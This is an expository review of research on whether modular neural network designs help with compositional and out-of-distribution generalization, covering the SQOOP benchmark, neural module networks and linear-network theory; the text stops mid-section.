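# Does modularity help neural networks generalize to new combinations and new conditions?

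## Modules, compositional generalization and the question at issue

In machine learning, modularity means dividing a neural network into parts that each do one job and that the network can reuse wherever that job comes up. Engineers design programs and computer hardware this way, and biologists often describe brains in similar terms. Many researchers expect modularity to help networks handle situations that were not in their training, especially new combinations of familiar elements. Others doubt that designers need to build modularity in, or that it matters much once a network is large enough.

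A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, measures the network's error on some of the examples, computes which direction of change in each parameter would reduce that error, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats. A low error on the training examples is only weak evidence that the network will do well on new ones, since it may have stored the examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those. Much of the dispute over modularity depends on how the held-out examples differ from the training ones.

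### Modules and who assigns their work

A module is a part of a network with its own parameters that can perform one subtask and be reused wherever that subtask recurs. In a modular architecture, the designer divides the network into modules before training. A monolithic network has no built-in division and may use all its parameters for every input. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, survey modular designs and find the same components in all of them: modules, a routing function that chooses which modules process a given input, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs.

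A toy task from Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, shows the pieces at work. The input is a pair of numbers, say 1 and 2, plus a label that selects addition or multiplication, so the right answer is either 3 or 2. Addition and multiplication are the task modules here: the true components from which someone built the data. They belong to the task, and they exist whether or not any part of a network corresponds to them. A monolithic network takes in numbers and label together and computes one answer. A modular network with $M$ modules computes $M$ answers, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_M$, and outputs the weighted sum

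$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \hat{y}_m$$

where $p_m$ is the routing weight, or how much module $m$ counts for this input.

In imposed modularity, the designer fixes the routing weights, so that one module always handles addition, for example, and another always handles multiplication. If the experimenter generated the data and supplies the true assignment, the network has an oracle decomposition. In learned modularity, the network learns the routing weights along with its other parameters, so it starts with separate modules but has to learn what each one does. The term "learned modularity" also covers an undivided network in which training happens to give different regions different functions.

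Mittal and colleagues show a failure called collapse, in which one module of a trained network never switches on while another handles two rules. Specialization is the degree to which each network module serves one task module and no other. A network can avoid collapse and still lack specialization if every module does part of the work of every task module.

Dividing a network's wiring into modules also does not guarantee that the modules will divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network from two modules of 25 neurons each, with dense connections inside the modules and sparse ones between them. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The task was well suited to a division of work, since each module had to recognize its own digit and, ideally, exchange a single bit with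 the other about whether the digits were both odd or both even. The standard score for modular wiring, $Q$, equals $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$ in this design, where $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. Its maximum is 0.5, when there are no such connections. Wiring counts as very modular when $Q$ is above 0.4, which here means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections exist. Specialization was still weak at that level on all three of the paper's measures, one of which was the damage caused by disabling a module. It rose sharply only as $Q$ came close to its maximum.

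### The counting argument

The main reason to expect a benefit from modules is a matter of counting. Suppose every task in some family combines $K$ task modules out of a stock of $M$. The number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{M}{K} = \frac{M!}{K!\,(M-K)!}$$

Choosing three components from 16 gives 560 possible combinations, and choosing six from 32 gives 906,192. Doubling both numbers multiplies the combinations by about 1,600. A network that stores a separate answer for each combination needs capacity and training examples for all 906,192, whereas one with 32 reusable parts and a working method for combining them needs, in principle, only enough examples to learn the parts and the method.

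Compositional generalization, which many authors call systematic generalization, is success on new combinations of components that each appeared in training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) define it formally in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. On their definition, a network generalizes compositionally if there is a set of training tasks, whose size grows more slowly than exponentially in $K$, such that any parameters that minimize the error on those tasks also minimize it on the whole family. They also require that the length of the shortest program that turns a choice of components into a task grow more slowly than exponentially in $K$. This excludes families in which every combination is a special case, where there would be nothing to reuse. Their experiments use sets of 8, 16 and 32 task modules.

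Each component must appear in training, because a network cannot learn a task module that is missing from every training task. Results therefore depend on coverage, meaning which components and combinations the training data contain.

Pfeiffer and colleagues give a practical example from dependency parsing, the task of marking which words in a sentence depend on which. Nobody has annotated the data needed to train a parser for Guaraní, a South American language. But an engineer can train one module for Guaraní and another for parsing, then plug both into the same network to parse Guaraní sentences, even though the two modules were not trained together.

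The counting shows that a compact solution exists, but not whether training will reach it or how many training examples are needed to reach a given error (the sample complexity). Memorizing the training combinations fits the training data just as well, so something else must lead the learner to favor the compact solution. Anything that favors one solution over others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias, and a modular architecture is one way for a designer to supply it.

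### The 1988 challenge

The debate predates current technology. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A traveller who relies on a phrase book lacks it. The traveller may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say the reverse, because each entry in the book is independent of the others.

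Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of parts, and that a part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. (Idioms like "kicked the bucket" are the exception.) The representations in neural networks of the time had no such parts, so the networks allowed for a mind that could think one thought but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a system of structured symbols, much as circuits implement a program.

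Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) asked for an explanation of systematicity, which a good test score does not provide. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly but does not explain why every speaker should have all four instead of three. Machine-learning experiments mostly measure behaviour, so a network could pass all of them and the 1988 question would remain unanswered. Behaviour on held-out cases is still the right measure for the narrower question of whether modules help.

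Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, sort the replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn into two groups. Some critics answered that people are less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others answered that networks with more sophisticated architectures can be more systematic than basic ones. The case for modules belongs to this second group. Lake and Baroni instead changed the training of a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on 100,000 small problems, each with its own randomly generated artificial language, so the network was trained directly on working out new combinations. They claimed to have met the challenge, which Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes the middle position that a gap between networks and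 people remains but is "smaller than ever before".

### Kinds of unseen case

Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. New combinations are one kind of difference.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, use simple pictures to separate several kinds of generalization. A test of new combinations pairs familiar shapes and sizes in new ways. For example, a model trained on small hearts and large squares might be tested on small squares and large hearts. An extrapolation test uses values outside the training range, such as hearts larger than any in training, and an interpolation test uses values from gaps within that range. Most of their 2,000 or more models did badly on all of these tests. On one dataset of coloured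 shapes in a room, though, the models largely handled new combinations and interpolation but still failed at extrapolation. Their answers tended to be too close to the training average. Scores from 2021 don't show how well current models generalize, but the kinds of test are still distinct.

A network can handle new word combinations and still fail when it has to produce longer outputs than it saw in training. Lake and Baroni also tested their method on a benchmark that translates commands like "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The error rate was 0.22% or lower on three tests of new word combinations, but 100% on a test that required longer outputs than those in training. In their artificial-language task, the same approach got 77.8% of longer outputs right, so performance on longer outputs seems to depend on what the training included.

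Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same dependence when they tested the most systematic version of the model. Its training had included rules with outputs of two to eight items. The model could learn a new word meaning "repeat this" for any number of repetitions from two to eight, though less reliably toward the upper end. It could not learn a word for one repetition or for nine. Results were uneven even for new combinations within the training range. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the model answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. Its perfect score on one set of new combinations therefore did not carry over to another. Nobody has given people the same queries, so we don't know how humans would compare.

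Learning tasks in sequence poses a different problem, called catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B may lose its ability to do A, because the updates for B overwrite parameters that A relied on. This can happen even when the test on A uses the kind of input that the network once handled well. Modules could help by confining the updates for B to parameters that A does not use, which is a separate benefit from recombining parts.

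These differences limit what a result can support. Mittal and colleagues, for example, test their networks out of distribution by widening the spread of the input numbers and changing the sequence length. If a modular network performs better on these tests, it handles those changes in range and length better, but its ability to recombine components remains untested.

### Four conditions, and a question about selection

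For the counting argument to give modular networks an advantage in practice, four things have to be true.

1. **The task has reusable parts.** If every combination behaves like an idiom, there is nothing to gain. In synthetic experiments the parts exist because the experimenter put them there. For real-world data, as Redhardt and colleagues point out, the process that generated the data is mostly unknown.
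2. **The architecture can express them.** It needs enough modules, of a suitable kind, and a suitable way to combine their outputs. Take tasks that each combine three of 16 components, and a network that can switch on only one module per input. Its modules would have to stand for whole trios, and there are 560 of those.
3. **Training finds them.** Mittal and colleagues found that networks left to learn the assignment of modules usually did worse than networks with the oracle decomposition. Redhardt and colleagues call it an open question when gradient descent is guaranteed to discover the compact solution.
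4. **A fair monolithic baseline does worse.** Fair means the same data, the same information about the task and a comparable number of parameters. Plain networks may also catch up with enough scale, as Redhardt and colleagues found on their task families.

The oracle decomposition helps identify which condition failed when a poor final score alone is not enough to tell. If performance jumps when the experimenter supplies the true assignment, the decomposition was useful but training had not found it.

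Even if all four conditions hold, and networks with reusable parts do better on unseen cases, training will not necessarily favour those networks. Gradient descent computes its steps from the training error, so better performance on held-out cases has no effect unless someone feeds it back into training. Lake and Baroni did this in two ways. Their training problems themselves required new combinations, and they kept the parameter values that scored best on 200 further languages held out for validation. Both methods reward success on new cases without inspecting how the network is organized inside, so they do not favour a neatly divided network over a tangled one that scores as well. Whether pressure to generalize would be enough to produce decomposable networks therefore depends on how often tangled networks can match the scores of divided ones, and on how easily training finds them.

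## Answering questions about unseen pairs of objects

In visual question answering, a network answers a question about an image. The questions have reusable parts. For example, "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?" A series of experiments on this task, mostly from 2015 to 2021, is useful here because it varied the modules and the connections between them separately.

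### Neural module networks

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design that builds a different network for each question from a shared set of small modules. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the modules attend[red] and attend[circle] produce heat maps of where the red things and the circles are in the image. The re-attend[above] module shifts the circle map upward to cover the area above the circles. Then combine[and] keeps the places that are high on both maps, and measure[is] checks whether anything is left. The word in brackets selects the module's parameters, so every question that mentions red uses the same attend[red].

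A standard parser found the grammatical relations between the words in each question, and fixed rules turned the resulting tree into a network of connected modules. The modules learned their functions during training. For example, attend[cat] learned to find cats because the network used it only in questions about cats.

On a synthetic set of 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the module network got 90.6% right. A network without modules got 65.3%, barely better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). When Andreas and colleagues removed from training all questions that needed six modules, the network still answered 89.7% of them correctly. The advantage nearly disappeared on photographs. The module network scored 42.7% alone and 54.8% when combined with an ordinary network that read the whole question, compared with 53.7% for the earlier design.

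The parser was a weak point. On CLEVR, a dataset of longer questions about computer-rendered scenes, it turned "What material is the big purple cylinder?" into fragments, none of which included the cylinder (*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, 2017). Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues had already made the wiring partly learnable in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016). Their parser proposed a few candidate networks, and a trained scorer chose among them. The scorer's reward increased with the probability that the chosen network gave to the right answer.

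Building such a network requires choosing a layout and a parametrization. The layout is the number and type of modules and the connections between them. The parametrization specifies which words in the question set each module's parameters. A designer can fix both or let training determine either one.

### The SQOOP test

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty et al., 2018) introduced a dataset, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), to test which of these decisions matter for new combinations. Each image shows five randomly placed characters, drawn from the 26 letters and 10 digits. Each question names two characters and one of four relations, for example "Is A left of B?" With 36 choices for the first character, 35 for the second and 4 relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

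The experimenters control coverage with $k$, the number of different right-hand objects paired with each left-hand object in training. This gives $36 \times 4 \times k$ training questions, and the remaining pairs make up the test. At $k=1$ a network trains on 144 questions and is tested on 4,896 new ones. Every training set has about a million examples, so a lower $k$ means more images per question. At $k=35$ every question appears in training, and only the test images are new.

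The $k=1$ split is hard because each left-hand object is always paired with the same right-hand object in training. A network can learn "A and B" as a single unit without learning what A means on its own. Cruder shortcuts don't work, because when the true answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the image still contains A, B, something else to the right of A and something else to the left of B.

The modular networks have three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, the two object modules each look at the image, and the relation module receives both of their outputs:

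$$f_R\big(f_X(\text{image}),\ f_Y(\text{image})\big)$$

In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next:

$$f_R\big(f_Y(f_X(\text{image}))\big)$$

Each object has the same module whether it appears on the left or right side of the question. Bahdanau and colleagues tried two kinds of module. The Residual module has separate weights for every word, while the Find module shares its main weights across all words and uses the word only to scale its internal signals.

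With the tree layout, both kinds of module solved every split almost perfectly, including $k=1$. The best generic networks, MAC and FiLM, did worse at $k=1$. MAC, which works through the question in 12 steps and can attend to different words at each step, answered 13.7% of the test questions wrongly on average. FiLM, which uses the question to rescale image features, got 34.7% wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Both had error rates below 1% at $k=35$, so they could do the task when they had seen all the pairs. Two simpler generic networks did not learn the task at any $k$.

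### Why the wiring matters

Besides having modules, the tree networks had an advantage over MAC and FiLM because their designers had assigned each word to a module. These two features are not enough to explain the tree networks' better results, since the chain networks had the same modules and word assignments but did worse than MAC and FiLM. The chain networks scored barely above chance at $k=1$ and still did badly at $k=18$. Five chain networks trained at $k=1$ hardly agreed with one another on the test questions (an agreement score of 0.05, where 0 is what chance would produce). The chain had little trouble at $k=35$, so it could represent the task, but what it learned from a few pairs did not carry over to others.

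So dividing the network into modules was not enough. In the tree, an object module receives the image in both training and testing. It can learn to output its object's position, and the relation module can then compare two positions regardless of which objects they belong to. In the chain, the module for B receives only the output of the module for A. At $k=1$, A is always paired with the same object in training, so the two modules can learn a format that no other module can use. A new pair then connects modules that were never trained together. Bahdanau and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. When they also gave the image to every module in the chain, performance rose to about the level of the generic networks.

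### Leaving the layout and the word assignment to training

To see whether training could find the tree, Bahdanau and colleagues built a network that mixed both layouts. Its probability of answering yes was

$$p(\text{yes}) = p(\text{tree})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{tree}) + p(\text{chain})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{chain})$$

and it learned $p(\text{tree})$ along with its other parameters. The starting value turned out to matter most.

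| Module type | Starting $p(\text{tree})$ | Test error, $k=1$ | Final $p(\text{tree})$, $k=1$ | Test error, $k=18$ | Final $p(\text{tree})$, $k=18$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
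| Find | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

At $k=1$, networks that started at 0.1 never moved toward the tree, and their errors were large. Presumably both layouts can fit 144 training questions, so switching would barely reduce the training error. This network also had only two layouts to choose from. In a realistic task the number of layouts grows exponentially, so the right one would start with a probability far below 0.1.

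The Residual network that started at 0.5 stayed near 0.5 throughout and still made few errors. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested its two layouts separately, it was about 99% accurate as a tree and about 60% accurate as a chain. The chain's answers were close to random, so they lowered the network's confidence but seldom overturned the tree's answer. The Find network that converged to the chain at $k=18$ also did unexpectedly well, making only 5.1% errors on a split where pure chains failed. Perhaps its modules had already learned to work independently early in training, when the network was still partly a tree.

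In a second experiment, the tree was fixed and the network had to learn which words each module should read. Each Find module started with random attention weights over the three words. At $k=1$, the lowest coverage, the average error was 27.2%, about twice MAC's, even though this network had the right layout. With one more partner per object ($k=2$), nine of ten runs were almost perfect and one failed with a 26% error rate. MAC needed more partners than that, as only one of its ten runs got below 1% error at $k=2$.

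### The MAC runs that succeeded

MAC's 13.7% is an average over very different outcomes. In 3 of 15 runs at $k=1$ the error rate was about 0.5%, close to the tree's. To see what these runs had in common, Bahdanau and colleagues looked at the attention that each of MAC's steps, or units, paid to the words of the question. They scored it with

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X,Y\}} \max_{k} \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1-\alpha_{k,R}}$$

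Here $k$ indexes the units (not the data splits), $\alpha_{k,w}$ is unit $k$'s attention to word $w$, and the division removes attention to the relation word. The score $\kappa$ is 1 if each object word has a unit devoted to it, and 0 if either object word gets no attention from any unit. In the runs that generalized perfectly, $\kappa$ was always close to 1, so these networks had learned to treat the two objects separately without being told to.

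That is a correlation across runs. Bahdanau and colleagues tried to show that it was causal by fixing MAC's attention by hand, so that half of the units read the first object and half read the second, but this version did worse than the successful runs. They suspected that the fixed attention interacted badly with the way MAC attends to the image.

MAC's size may also have mattered. The error was 28.7% with one unit instead of 12, and 9.1% with 24. Doubling the width of each unit brought the error down to 4.6%, but doubling it again gave 8.4%. Bahdanau and colleagues did not consider any of these improvements a significant narrowing of the gap to the tree. Each setting had five runs, with a spread about as large as the averages, so it is unclear from these results whether a larger MAC would have closed the gap. Stronger weight decay, a standard way to discourage overfitting, increased the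 errors.

### How finely to divide the network

SQOOP always uses the same arrangement of modules and changes only the words, but modules were originally supposed to work in any arrangement. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this in *CLOSURE* (2019), a set of questions that combine familiar CLEVR phrases in ways that never occur in CLEVR. Module networks often did poorly on these questions, even when given the correct layout. They did much better with a new module that passed on a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a full map of image features, so the form of the modules' outputs affects how well they recombine.

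D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, asked how specialized each module should be. They split a question-answering network into three stages: an encoder that extracts features from the image, intermediate modules that the layout connects, and a classifier that gives the answer. Each stage could have one module for all subtasks, one per group of related subtasks (such as all colours or all spatial relations), or one per subtask. SQOOP's Find module is an example of the first option, and its Residual module is an example of the last. They supplied the correct layout throughout, so the results concern only the modules.

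D'Amario and colleagues mainly tested networks on handwritten digits that varied in category, colour, size and brightness, with 450 possible combinations. The networks trained on some combinations and then answered questions about others. Every design scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, designs with a separate encoder for each group of subtasks did best on all four tasks, and a single shared module at every stage did worst, with gaps of around 15 percentage points in some cases. A separate module for every subtask at every stage also did clearly worse than the grouped designs. Dividing the encoder helped more than dividing the later stages, and dividing the classifier alone made no difference. An encoder used only for colour questions may be less likely to associate a colour with the digits it appeared on, but the study did not establish the mechanism. Training on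 ten times as many images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new combinations in the two tasks where they tried it.

They also made a harder version of SQOOP in which each image contains only the two characters in the question, so each character shares images with only one other. In the original, all kinds of characters appear together in the images, and only the questions are restricted.

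| Test accuracy on SQOOP | Five objects per image | Two objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Residual modules | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| Tree, Find modules | 99.8% | 84% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |

The tree network still scored highest, but its score was no longer near-perfect. Its result on the original test had depended partly on images that showed the objects alongside a variety of other objects. D'Amario and colleagues add that the comparison with MAC and FiLM is not direct, because the experimenters gave the tree networks the best layout.

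On a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing, giving the vector-passing network eight encoders, one per group of subtasks, raised its accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2% to 77.3% but lowered its accuracy on the training colours from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose most on questions about whether two objects had the same size, from 75% to 88%, and on questions about identifying an object's shape, from 40% to 52%. It fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two objects had the same shape, on which FiLM got 97%.

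The result reversed on the CLOSURE questions, where the eight encoders made the network worse on all seven question types. On one type with the word "or", accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 70.3%. No other experiment tested the network on layouts that were absent from training. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that having more modules allows a greater variety of networks, so a new layout can produce a network less like any it was trained as. Finer division therefore helped with new combinations of image features but hurt with new arrangements of the modules, at least in this one pilot comparison.

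### What became of the benchmark and the claim

After researchers concluded that module networks need the right layout and don't reliably learn it, some tried to make the layout easier to learn. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, treated layouts as sentences in a language that one network writes and another carries out. At intervals they replaced both with fresh networks and gave the new writer only limited training on its predecessor's layouts. Networks learn regular patterns faster than special cases, so the regular patterns tend to survive. The method still needed some correct layouts as examples, but with 100 it performed about as well on CLEVR as earlier systems that had used 1,000 or 18,000. It also generalized better to new question forms than the same networks did without the replacement.

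Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues rebuilt the modules out of transformers in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022). Their networks beat standard transformers by more than 30% on new compositions of subtasks. Both composing modules for each question and specializing each module in one subtask contributed to the improvement.

In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) used SQOOP to test a network whose six modules divide the image among themselves and learn when to exchange messages, with no layout from the designers. It reached 72.9% accuracy at $k=1$, 5.1 points above the best of the other networks they tried, including FiLM and a transformer. From $k=8$ upward the leading networks were about equal. When all six modules shared one set of recurrent weights, accuracy at $k=1$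 fell to 67.0%, although the shared version also had fewer parameters. Swapping which module handled which region of the image reduced a trained network's accuracy to chance, so the modules were not interchangeable. Willems and colleagues left out the tree network because it needs a layout made by hand. They also did not test MAC, whose 2018 average of about 86% was higher than any of their results at $k=1$, though the training set-ups differ. On this split, learned decomposition remains well short of the hand-made tree from 2018. All of these are small networks trained for one task, so the results don't show what large pretrained models can do.

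Ordinary transformers can handle unseen pairs when training coverage is broader. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small transformers to match captions such as "3 is on the left of 7" to one-dimensional images ten pixels long. They trained the networks on every ordered pair from one set of objects, then tested them on pairs of five other objects that the networks had only seen alone. Accuracy was high once training included enough different objects, but showing the same pairs in more positions made little difference.

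## Linear networks in which module specialization can be calculated

The networks in the SQOOP experiments were too complicated for anyone to calculate in advance how training would change their modules. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) uses linear networks, which are simple enough for that calculation because each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Linear networks can't do much, but the equations that describe their learning can be solved exactly, and the solution shows how each part of the data affects each part of the network.

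### Data that a network can fit in two ways

The paper's main example has eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. The input has three compositional features, one for each property, with values of +1 or −1. Four of the eight objects share each value of a feature. The input also has eight identity features, one for each object. An object's own identity feature has the value $r$, and the other seven are 0. The network must produce compositional outputs, each equal to one of the compositional input features, and an identity output for every object.

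Suppose one output has to be +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. The network can copy the colour feature, store the right answer for each of the eight identity features, or do some of both. All of these fit the training data equally well. But only copying the colour feature works fully for an object missing from training, because training never adjusted the weights on that object's identity feature.

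Jarvis and colleagues give a more natural example. If many of the pictures used to train a "red" module show a Ferrari logo, the module may not specialize in the colour, because it can identify those pictures by the logo instead.

### Rank and the number of examples needed

The rank of a set of examples is the largest number of examples that can be chosen from it so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With size, shape and colour written in that order, a large red square is (1, 1, 1), a large blue square is (1, 1, −1) and a large red circle is (1, −1, 1). Adding the blue square to the red circle and subtracting the red square gives (1, −1, −1), which is a large blue circle. A linear network's output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of its outputs, so a network that gives the correct output for the first three objects must also give the correct output for the large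 blue circle. The four small objects are these four with every sign reversed, so the network gets them right too.

The compositional part of the problem therefore has rank 3. The identity features raise the rank of the whole problem to 8, because no sum of other objects' identity features produces the identity feature of a new object. A network that learns the problem as a whole needs all eight objects in training.

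Three objects determine the compositional part only if none is the opposite of another. The eight objects form four pairs of opposites, so a set of three without opposites takes one object from each of three pairs. This is true of $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ of the 56 possible sets (57%). Of the 70 sets of four objects, 64 are enough (91%), and the other six consist of two complete pairs. Any five objects are enough. The fraction of examples needed shrinks as the number of features grows. Ten features give 1,024 different examples, but ten independent ones determine the whole compositional part.

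Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding a part of the problem that has a lower rank than the whole and learning it separately from the rest. They trained undivided linear networks on three of the eight objects and tested them on the other five. With only compositional features, the network generalized, but they don't count this as systematic because there was nothing to separate out. With only identity features, the test error never fell. With both, the network did badly even on the compositional outputs, although the easier problem was still part of the harder one. Removing the identity outputs did not fix this while the identity inputs remained.

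### How a mode is learned

The networks have one hidden layer and compute $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$, where $W^1$ and $W^2$ are the weights of the two layers. The overall mapping is a sum of modes, each of which links a pattern of input features to a pattern of output features. The data determine the patterns, and training changes only the strength $\pi$ of each mode:

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right) e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

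Here $t$ is the number of passes through the training data and $\pi_0$ is the strength at the start. The value $\lambda$ measures how strongly the input and output patterns go together in the data, and $\delta$ measures how strongly the input pattern itself is present. The time constant $\tau$ is longer when the learning rate is smaller. A mode that starts small stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at $\lambda/\delta$. It reaches half that value at

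$$t = \frac{\tau}{2\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\lambda}{\delta\pi_0} - 1\right)$$

so modes with a large $\lambda$ come first.

In the eight-object problem with $r = 1$, $\lambda$ takes only three values. It is 9/8 for properties that appear in both the input and the output, 3/8 for properties with no output of their own, and 1/8 for the identity information that the properties do not account for. The network therefore learns a property like colour nine times as fast as that remaining identity information.

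However, the difference in speed does not separate copying from memorizing. The colour feature and the identity features of the red objects always occur together in the data, so they belong to the same input pattern, and the corresponding outputs likewise belong to the same output pattern. As the mode grows, it strengthens every connection between the two patterns, including those from the identity inputs to the colour output. Jarvis and colleagues use this to prove that an undivided network never learns a systematic mapping on any dataset of this type. They also simulated four other learning rules, which changed the speed of learning but led to the same modes.

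### Dividing the outputs, then the inputs as well

A designer can give the network two separate hidden layers, one for the compositional outputs and one for the identity outputs, with both layers receiving the whole input. The two groups of outputs then depend on different modes, so learning one group no longer implies progress on the other. But the identity inputs still influence the compositional outputs.

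Only a complete division removes that influence. One module then connects compositional inputs to compositional outputs, and the other connects identity inputs to identity outputs. The compositional module learns a rank-3 problem and meets the definition. If it also handles even one block of identity outputs, it behaves like the undivided network.

The equations also give the size of the effect. The table shows the weights on the colour output after training on all eight objects with $r = 1$. The last column shows the weights after training on four objects in which the three properties are balanced and uncorrelated.

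| Network | Weight from the colour feature | Weight from each identity feature | Colour output for an unseen red object (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 8/9 | ±1/9 | 0.8 |
| Outputs divided | 8/9 | ±1/9 | 0.8 |
| Inputs and outputs divided | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So dividing only the outputs changes the course of learning but not the final answer about colour. If the training set has $N$ balanced examples and the input contains $k$ copies of the identity features, an undivided network's compositional outputs for unseen examples are $N/(N + kr^2)$ of the correct size. Doubling $r$ to 2 would lower the 0.8 in the table to 0.5. With 1,000 balanced examples and $r = 1$, the fraction would be 0.999.

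The theorem counts any influence of the identity inputs, however small, as a failure. But an output of 0.8 instead of 1 still has the right sign, so the undivided network would score perfectly on a test of only whether the object was red or blue.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, found the same kind of shrinkage in kernel models, in which the internal features are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights. They call it a memorization leak. In one of their tasks, the model has to add the hidden values of two symbols. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of $p$ chosen symbols. If the values average zero, the answers for new pairs are too small by a factor

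$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the model represents each single symbol as opposed to the pair as a unit. When $S$ is 1/2, the model represents only single symbols and $m$ is 1. When $S$ is 0.4, $m$ is 2/3 for $p = 1$ and 8/9 for $p = 4$.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same pattern when they trained three types of deep image network on pictures instead of symbols. The networks' answers for new pairs were too small but still rose roughly in line with the correct values, and larger training sets reduced the shortfall.

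Other shortcuts can harm generalization more. In a second task, a context cue determined which of two features gave the right category. On the hardest split, the cue alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the deep networks scored worse than chance on the held-out combinations.

### The three-digit test

To test a nonlinear network, Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. Each image had a compositional label with 30 entries, ten for each digit, and an identity label with 1,000 entries, one for each number. A dense convolutional network (a standard design for images) computed both labels from the same hidden layers. A split network had two parallel sets of convolutional layers, one for each label, with half as many filters in each. Both sets received the whole image, so only the outputs were divided between them.

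Over ten runs, the split network's average error on the digit labels fell to nearly zero on both training and test images. The dense network generalized equally well at first but far worse by the end. Its training error on the digit labels could not converge until its error on the number labels was also low. Neither network generalized on the number labels, and the split network's training error on them levelled off at about 40% of its starting value.

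The experiment shows that training a network to memorize one label can spoil the features it needs for another. It is weaker evidence about modules, because the half of the split network that predicts digits shares no layers with the other half, so it is effectively an ordinary undivided network trained on digit labels alone. Leaving out the number labels should have worked just as well. Jarvis and colleagues also multiplied the number labels by 10, which gives them more weight in the training error, although they found the same effects over a wide range of scales.

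The linear theory doesn't fully predict this result either, because dividing the outputs of a linear network leaves the final compositional mapping unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that an image has no ready-made identity feature for the number 427, so the shortcut has to develop in the hidden layers, and training on the number labels makes that more likely.

### Linear networks without the shortcut

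The theorem about undivided networks applies only to data with identity features in both the input and the output. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) used small artificial worlds to show that undivided linear networks can learn compositional rules without such a shortcut. Each entity has a learned position $\mathbf{x}$ and each relation a learned displacement $\mathbf{r}$. For each fact that relation $r$ leads from $a$ to $b$, training adjusts them until $\mathbf{x}_a + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{x}_b$. One relation, $z$, always has the same result as $x$ followed by $y$, so the correct law is $\mathbf{r}_z = \mathbf{r}_x + \mathbf{r}_y$. The network has to discover this law from the facts.

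Rydel's criterion for when this is possible resembles the rank argument. Each training fact constrains a combination of positions and displacements. The facts determine the law if and only if the combination $\mathbf{r}_x + \mathbf{r}_y - \mathbf{r}_z$ lies within the space they constrain.

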